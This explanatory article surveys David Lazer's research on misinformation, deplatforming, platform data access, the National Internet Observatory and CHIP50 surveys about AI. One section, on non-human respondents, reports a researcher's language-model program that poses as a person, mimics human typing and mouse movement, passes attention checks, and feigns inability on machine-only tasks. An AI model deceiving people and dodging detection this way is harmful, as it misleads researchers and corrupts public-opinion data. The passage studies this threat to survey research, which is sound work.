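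Other proposals try to avoid some of these drawbacks. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, platforms can identify heavy sharers of misinformation fairly safely, because a classifier that is wrong 10–20% of the time is very unlikely to be wrong about dozens of posts by one person. This holds only if the errors are independent. A classifier that misclassifies one website will misclassify every link to it, so someone who often shares links to that site could be wrongly identified as a heavy sharer of misinformation. In a mathematical model described in Duke Today, limiting how many times, or to how many people, users can forward a message raises the proportion of true messages in circulation.

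### The removals after 6 January 2021

Twitter removed Donald Trump's account and about 70,000 others within days of the attack on the US Capitol. Stefan McCabe, Diogo Ferrari, Jon Green, Lazer and Esterling examined the result in *Nature* in 2024, using data on more than 500,000 active members of the panel.

Misinformation from the removed accounts stopped. It was harder to tell whether the people who remained also shared less of it, so the researchers compared those who had followed removed accounts with those who had not. In an invented example, followers go from 100 misleading links a day to 60, and non-followers from 50 to 40. The extra fall among followers is 40 − 10 = 30 links, which can be attributed to the removals if both groups would otherwise have fallen by the same amount.

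Followers' sharing fell further. But the removals came within days of the riot, and the riot itself may have silenced or embarrassed these same followers. The end of the election dispute may also have left them with less to share. The authors concluded that the removals had reduced misinformation, but for these reasons they declined to say by how much. Many heavy sharers whom Twitter had not removed also left. The number of panel members sharing material about QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory, fell from roughly 650 to about 200 in two weeks, and the data cannot show how many of those who left moved elsewhere.

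*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that researchers have reached no consensus on whether removals work, partly because people may move to less regulated platforms and see more radical content there. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that vaccine-related content from a community of right-wing US leaders fell sharply after the same removals, then partly recovered. The *Nature* study is good evidence that a platform can quickly reduce misinformation on its own site, but it provides little evidence about what people believed afterwards.

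### Scores for websites and for stories

With the full panel, Yang and colleagues calculated partisan audience scores for more than 129,000 websites, over ten times as many as earlier datasets covered. They also measured how local each site's audience is:

localness = sum over all states of F(site) × log₂(F(site) / F(all))

F(site) is the proportion of the site's sharers who live in a given state, and F(all) is the same proportion for the whole panel. In a country of four equally large states, a site with sharers spread evenly scores 0, because every ratio F(site) / F(all) is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A site with all its sharers in one state scores 1 × log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2. CNN scores 0.013, and the Oklahoma City station News 9 scores 2.072. With these scores, researchers who study the decline of local newspapers no longer need hand-made lists of local outlets.

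The scores are public, but access to the underlying counts by age, race, party and state requires an application and a signed agreement. The data run from May 2011 to April 2022. Twitter has since closed the channels researchers used to collect them, so nobody can easily repeat the work.

In *Curation Bubbles* (*American Political Science Review*, 2025), Green, McCabe, Lazer and others objected to scoring whole sites, and their objection applies to these scores too. Suppose that 0.4% of Republicans and 0.1% of Democrats share one story from a newspaper, and that the proportions are reversed for another story. The first story scores (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.6 and the second −0.6. If nobody shares both, the newspaper scores 0 and looks like common ground, although Republicans and Democrats tend to share different articles from it. The problem is worst for outlets near the middle of the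 scale. Studies that found little political segregation by comparing websites may therefore have underestimated it.

### The 2020 election studies with Meta

Twitter data show what people post, but only the platform has a full record of what it showed them. For the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to work with a team of outside academics led by Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker. Lazer was a member of the team and the second author of one of the four papers it published in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

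That paper, led by Sandra González-Bailón, covered the political news that 208 million American Facebook users could see and did see. Liberal and conservative audiences overlapped little, and the split was uneven, with a large body of news that almost only conservatives saw. Of the political news links that Meta's fact-checking partners had rated false, 97% reached more conservatives than liberals. In a separate experiment led by Andrew Guess, the researchers gave some users a chronological feed instead of the one ranked by Facebook's algorithm. After three months, these users had spent less time on the platform and seen more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed.

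The arrangement drew criticism from the start. Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics could request only analyses they knew were possible. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. The academics pointed out that they had taken no money from Meta, had registered their analyses in advance and had final say over the text.

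In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues estimated that emergency changes Facebook made to its algorithm around the election had cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. The ordinary feed in Guess's experiment therefore contained less misinformation than usual for part of the study, which could make the algorithm look better than it normally was. Guess's team replied that the comparison was still valid for the feeds as they then operated, and that they had warned in the paper that results might differ under other conditions. Their reply defends the experiment, but not the conclusion many readers drew from it about Facebook's algorithm in general.

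Lazer and his co-authors call the project "one powerful model" in *Enhancing the ethics of user-sourced online data collection and sharing* (Meyer, Basl and colleagues, 2023), but they note that no company, including Meta, has committed to doing it again.

### The National Internet Observatory

Only the platform and the user have a record of which posts the user was shown, so if the company will not share its record, researchers can ask users for theirs. Lazer, Christo Wilson and the computer scientist David Choffnes set up the National Internet Observatory at Northeastern to collect these records from volunteers on a large scale. The National Science Foundation funded it with a $15.7 million grant, announced in October 2021 (Northeastern News, 2021). Many research teams share the data, so they do not each have to recruit their own volunteers.

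Participants in the National Internet Observatory install a browser extension, a phone app or both, and answer occasional surveys. The Observatory's *Join Today!* offers $10 for 30 days' use of one of them and $15 for more than one. According to its *FAQ*, the extension can record which sites a person visits and whether they are actively using the browser. It can also save copies of some pages as they appeared on the screen, including Google results, YouTube and ChatGPT. It collects nothing from private windows. The phone app records which apps people open and for how long.

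The consent form presents one idea per screen and includes seven questions to check understanding. Anyone who gets fewer than five right must try again and pass before joining. One question asks whether the Observatory can guarantee that nobody will ever identify participants, and the correct answer is no. Participants appear in the data under a code, but if they search for their own name, the data will include it.

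Meyer and colleagues explain that signing a form is not enough, partly because the risks can change afterwards. Searching for information about abortion carried little legal risk in the United States until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, after which records of those searches could become dangerous in some states. The records also contain posts by friends who never agreed to take part. The Observatory therefore reminds participants that they are enrolled and lists the studies that use their data. However, it indefinitely keeps the data of people who withdraw, which is harder to reconcile with this care.

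Researchers apply with a description of their study and its risks, complete ethics training, and have their university sign a data use agreement. They then work on the Observatory's own computers, and staff check every graph and table before it leaves the system. Each result must use data from at least 30 people, according to Quintana Mathé's *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet*, a set of slides from Lazer's lab. Only academics can apply under the current call for proposals, although the FAQ also mentions journalists.

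The National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers* puts total enrolment since November 2022 at about 10,000, with 2,000 to 3,000 people active at a time. Keeping them is difficult. Quintana Mathé gives a monthly dropout rate of about 21%, at which only half of any group of recruits would remain after three months. Replacing those who leave costs roughly $50 a person. The slides also compare active participants with the country as a whole:

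| Group | Active participants | National figure |
|---|---|---|
| High school education or less | 17% | 38% |
| Aged 65 or over | 7% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 19% |
| Extremely liberal | 13% | 5% |
| Conservative (not "slightly" or "extremely") | 11% | 22% |

Many participants are also professional survey takers. Weighting can correct for age and education, but not for whatever makes someone willing to have their browsing recorded.

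Even so, the lab used the panel to repeat the study of exposure and engagement on Google in a few weeks, whereas the original had taken years. With about three times as many users, it found the same pattern. It also extended the comparison to Facebook, where the share of news visits that led to unreliable sites was three times as high as on Google.

By 2026 the Observatory had become a source for research on AI as much as on social media. *Beyond APIs*, its outline for a May 2026 tutorial, lists conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini among the datasets open to applicants. Its *Approved Projects* lists more than 50 studies, many of them about chatbots or AI summaries in search. One examines whether people who see an AI summary check it, and another looks at how users react when an update changes a chatbot's personality.

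Researchers using the Observatory do not have to ask platforms for data, but they still depend on the companies' software. Its extension runs in browsers built on Google's Chromium code, and its apps need Android or Apple's iOS. The Observatory also cannot change what a platform shows people, as the Meta team did in its experiments. It depends heavily on one funder. The federal grant record on HigherGov shows $16.2 million and an end date of 30 September 2026. The Observatory plans to keep collecting data indefinitely, so it needs an extension of the grant or money from elsewhere.

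## Surveys on AI and his public positions

Lazer uses surveys from the Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50), a 50-state project he co-leads, to study whether people trust the companies that make chatbots and whether they expect AI to affect their jobs. Browsing records show which chatbots people open, but not these attitudes.

### From the COVID States Project to CHIP50

CHIP50 began in April 2020 as the COVID States Project. Lazer set it up with Matthew Baum and Roy Perlis of Harvard, Katherine Ognyanova of Rutgers, James Druckman, then at Northwestern University, and others. Each state was making its own decisions about lockdowns and masks, but a national poll of 1,000 people includes only one or two from Wyoming. The team therefore surveyed about 20,000 people every month or two.

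Repeating the surveys let the team track slow changes. Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, including Lazer, reported in *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) that the share of adults who had a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. As the pandemic receded, the team widened its questions to politics and civic life and renamed the project.

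Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, describe how the survey works:

1. PureSpectrum, a market research company, finds respondents online. They opt in, so this is a nonprobability sample.
2. Quotas in each state keep the sample close to the state's population in race and ethnicity, age and gender.
3. The team then weights the answers so that the whole sample matches the US population on those traits, on education, and on whether people live in urban, suburban or rural areas.

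Suppose that 60% of a sample has a college degree, compared with 40% of the population, and that 60% of the graduates and 30% of the non-graduates use AI. The raw figure for AI use is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%. Weighting the sample to match the population's education levels gives 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%. The weighted figure is correct only if the non-graduates in the sample use AI as often as non-graduates who never take online surveys.

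### AI Across America, 2025

*AI Across America* reports on a survey about AI that nearly 21,000 people answered between 10 April and 5 June 2025. Half of them had used at least one major AI tool, according to the Shorenstein Center's summary of the report, *CHIP50 Report #116* (2025). West Virginia, at 33%, was the only state below 40%. ChatGPT was the most widely used tool, at 37%, compared with 26% for Google's Gemini and 18% for Microsoft's Copilot. Users tended to be younger, richer and better educated than non-users, and only a small proportion used the tools often.

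In every state, more people worried about too little regulation of AI than about too much, but over a third of respondents were unsure. Concern about too little oversight was strongest in Missouri and Washington, and concern about government overreach was strongest in New York and Tennessee, according to Northeastern Global News' *Half of US adults now use AI*, so the states did not divide along the usual party lines. These rankings are less certain than the national figures because an average state had about 420 respondents, and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

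Majorities in all 50 states expected AI to affect their jobs within five years. Expectations were highest in states such as California, Massachusetts and Texas and lower from Iowa to West Virginia, according to the takeaways reprinted by Price (2025) in *New Report*. The question covered any effect on their jobs, so the figures do not measure fear of unemployment.

The report came out soon after the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state regulation of AI. Lazer's co-author John Wihbey told Northeastern Global News that the Trump administration's preference for federal control was "a little out of step" with conservatives' usual distrust of federal regulation. Another co-author, the doctoral student Ata Uslu, said the federal government should treat state bills as a "policy lab".

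### The AI & Society Survey, 2026

A larger survey of 38,375 respondents followed from 21 June to 11 August 2026. The resulting series of reports includes *Divided on AI, Wary of Its Power*, *AI in the Hiring Room*, and *AI and Time at Work*.

Distrust of AI companies was highest among independents, at 66%. Democrats and Republicans were within four percentage points of each other on four policy questions about job retraining, lifelong learning accounts, exports of advanced AI and the influence of technology leaders. Only 22% of respondents would support a new AI data centre in their own community, and 54% would not. Among Republican men with graduate degrees, however, 70% were in favour. This result needs checking against another sample, because a few careless respondents who agree with everything can noticeably raise the figure in a small subgroup.

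*AI and Time at Work*, published in November 2026, covers the 20,275 respondents with jobs. Of these, 45% used AI for work at least once a month, and 33% used it that often and said it saved them at least an hour a week. Eight percent of workers accounted for half of the hours saved. When Lazer and his co-authors valued each hour by household income, the top 10% of workers accounted for 68% of the total value.

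| Comparison | Higher group: say AI saves them at least an hour a week | Lower group |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Information and technology, 74% | Hospitality and service, 20% |
| Education | Graduate degree, 59% | High school, 20% |
| Household income | $100,000 or more, 54% | Under $50,000, 19% |
| Age | 25 to 44, 39% | 18 to 24, 25% |
| Gender | Men, 38% | Women, 27% |
| Formal training from the employer (AI users only) | Trained, 83% | Not trained, 67% |

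Workers with graduate degrees are more likely than high school graduates to save time with AI, mostly because more of them use it. 74% use it monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. Dividing the share who save time by the share who use AI gives about 80% of users with graduate degrees and 67% of users with high school diplomas. If high school graduates were as likely to use AI as people with graduate degrees, and 67% of users still benefited, about 49% of all high school graduates would save time, closing roughly three-quarters of the gap. The difference between trained and untrained users is harder to interpret, because employers that offer training may also be those whose work best suits AI.

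Employers may fill the time that AI saves with more work. Where almost everyone at a workplace used AI, 66% of workers said that their employer now expected more work from them, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. The youngest workers were the most pessimistic: 27% of those aged 18 to 24 expected AI to have only a negative effect on their job over the next five years, compared with about 15% of those aged 25 to 64.

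Lazer and colleagues disclose that they used AI throughout their work on the report, including to query the survey data, compute figures and draft text. The survey's weighted tables are public, so outsiders can check at least some of the numbers.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 2025 summaries call the CHIP50 sample "nationally representative", which here means that it matches the population on the traits used for quotas and weights. It does not mean that everyone had a known chance of selection, as in a random sample. The large number of respondents does little to make up for this. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018) that the error of an unweighted sample average is

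error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. With 265 million adults and 38,375 respondents, the square root is about 83. On a yes-or-no question that splits the country evenly, σ is 0.5, so a correlation of 0.001 gives an error of 0.001 × 83 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points. The margin of error for a random sample of the same size would be half a point. Weighting reduces this error to the extent that it removes the correlation.

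Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, including Meng, found in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) that a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the vaccination rate by 17 percentage points. A more carefully drawn panel of about 1,000 people came close to the official figure.

At least one comparison with outside data supports the accuracy of the COVID States surveys. Santillana, Uslu and colleagues reported in *Tracking COVID-19 Infections Using Survey Data on Rapid At-Home Tests* (2024) that infections among respondents closely followed official counts until home tests became common. After that, respondents reported many more infections than the official counts included, as one would expect when people test at home and don't tell health officials. This does not guarantee accuracy on AI, since people who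 take online surveys for money probably use computers more than others do.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 people from a probability-based panel at almost the same time, which offers a more direct check. Its report, *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, found that 61% opposed a data centre near their home, compared with 54% in the CHIP50 survey. It also found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, which fits the direction of the 2025 CHIP50 result. The seven-point difference on data centres may come from the wording or the samples. Wording can matter a great deal. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that 37% of respondents in a Pew survey chose a middle answer about AI when they had the option. A 2026 survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but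 They Don’t Want It in Charge* is a weaker check on CHIP50 because it also recruited through PureSpectrum and would share any faults in that company's pool of respondents.

Workers may also misjudge how many hours AI saves them. In an experiment with 16 experienced programmers, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that AI tools made them 19% slower, although afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Tools have improved since then, but people may be no better at estimating what they gain. If a few workers exaggerated, the hours saved would also look more concentrated than they are. The survey is therefore better evidence of which workers feel that AI helps them than of how much output it adds.

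### Respondents that are not people

Opt-in surveys have long attracted people who click through the questions to get paid. *Online Opt-in Polls Can Produce Misleading Results* (Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter, 2024) describes a test in which 12% of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

AI makes the problem of unreliable survey responses worse. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, described a program he built to answer surveys by itself. He gave it an invented person's age, education and politics, and it answered to match. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. Across 6,000 trials it passed 99.8% of attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. When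 he set it tasks that only a machine can do, it responded as if it could not do them.

Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 election, when the races were close. In a survey the size of CHIP50's, about 500 fake supporters, costing about $25 at Westwood's price, would raise support for a local data centre from 22% to 23% if everyone answered the question. In an average state, with some 750 respondents, ten would produce the same increase.

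His experiment shows that machines can pose as survey respondents, but not how many do so in actual surveys. Quotas and weights cannot remove them, because a program can give whatever demographic answers the survey still needs. People probably use such programs more often to make money than to manipulate results. Fraud of that kind would not push the results towards one party, but it would fill the data with a model's guesses about what people think, which is especially awkward in a survey about AI.

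### Algorithms as a subject of study

Lazer states his positions most clearly in his articles on algorithms. In 2015 three Facebook researchers, Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, reported in *Science* how much news from the opposing political side reached 10.1 million users. The feed's ranking reduced it by 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals. Users' choices about what to click reduced it by a further 17% for conservatives and 6% for liberals.

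Lazer wrote the accompanying commentary, *The Rise of the Social Algorithm*. He used the term for programs that assess people, infer what they want and customize what they see. He cited Google's change from a single ranking to results that depend on the user, although his own audits found little personalization of political searches. He welcomed Facebook's decision to publish the study, but argued that the effects of such algorithms needed continued scrutiny because a company can change its algorithm at any time. He also called for a field of research devoted to these algorithms.

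*Machine Behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2019, made a broader version of this proposal. Iyad Rahwan, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the 23 authors, who included Lazer, Mislove and Pentland. They argued that the engineers who build AI systems should not be the only people who study them, because much of what a system does appears only when it meets real users and other machines. They borrowed four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen had asked about animals. Birdsong and a news feed show how the questions carry over:

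| Question | Birdsong | A news feed |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what produces the behaviour now? | Hormones and signals from other birds | Inputs such as a user's past clicks |
| Development: how did the individual acquire it? | Learning from adult birds | Training data and the engineers' choices |
| Function: what purpose does it serve? | Attracting a mate | Keeping users on the site, which earns money from advertising |
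| Evolution: how did it spread and change? | Inheritance and natural selection | Companies copy and adapt designs that succeed |

The article applied these questions at three levels: single machines, groups of machines, and machines together with people. An audit with test accounts mostly studies a single machine. Trading programs that react to each other's orders form a group. Google Flu Trends belongs to the third level because the search engine and its users influenced each other.

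A letter to *Nature* dismissed the idea as "old wine in new bottles". The complaint is partly fair, since cybernetics had studied control in animals and machines together since the 1940s, and the 2019 article cites Herbert Simon's call 50 years earlier for a science of artificial things. But the article's argument about who should do this research does not depend on the idea being new. Another objection is that comparing machines with animals draws attention away from the companies responsible. Rahwan and his co-authors answered that owners are liable when their dogs bite someone, but that studying how dogs behave is still useful.

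Researchers need criteria as well as observations to judge whether an algorithm's behaviour is bad. Lazer, Briony Swire-Thompson and Wilson proposed such criteria in *A Normative Framework for Assessing the Information Curation Algorithms of the Internet* (2024). For individuals, they ask whether the information serves the user's interests, whether it is accurate, and whether it is so enticing that people cannot easily turn away, which they call "agency hacking". For society, they ask whether an algorithm damages civic life, for example by increasing polarization, whether it harms some groups more than others, and whether it gives the platform an unfair advantage over competitors. These criteria can conflict, since a feed that gives partisans exactly what they want could serve their interests and still increase polarization.

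### Access without permission

*Machine Behaviour* warned that researchers who create false profiles to test a site may break its terms of service and face legal action. Two of Lazer's colleagues, Wilson and Mislove, had already gone to court because they feared that US law made such tests a crime. They were among the plaintiffs in a case that the American Civil Liberties Union brought in 2016. In 2020 a federal judge held that breaking a site's terms in this way was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Companies can still close researchers' accounts or sue them on other grounds.

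Lazer has also supported independent access through the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which began in 2022 and opposes obstruction by both governments and companies. In 2023 the coalition sued Texas over its ban on TikTok on state devices and networks, which prevented staff at public universities from using them to study the app. A federal judge upheld the ban that December.

### His statements on AI

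Lazer's main publications on AI in 2025 and 2026 are the co-written survey reports, which mostly describe public opinion. The most pointed passage is in *AI and Time at Work*, where Lazer and colleagues say the uneven time savings raise the questions of whether AI will amplify existing inequalities in the US economy and what part retraining could play. He has made no known public statement on AI alignment or catastrophic risk.
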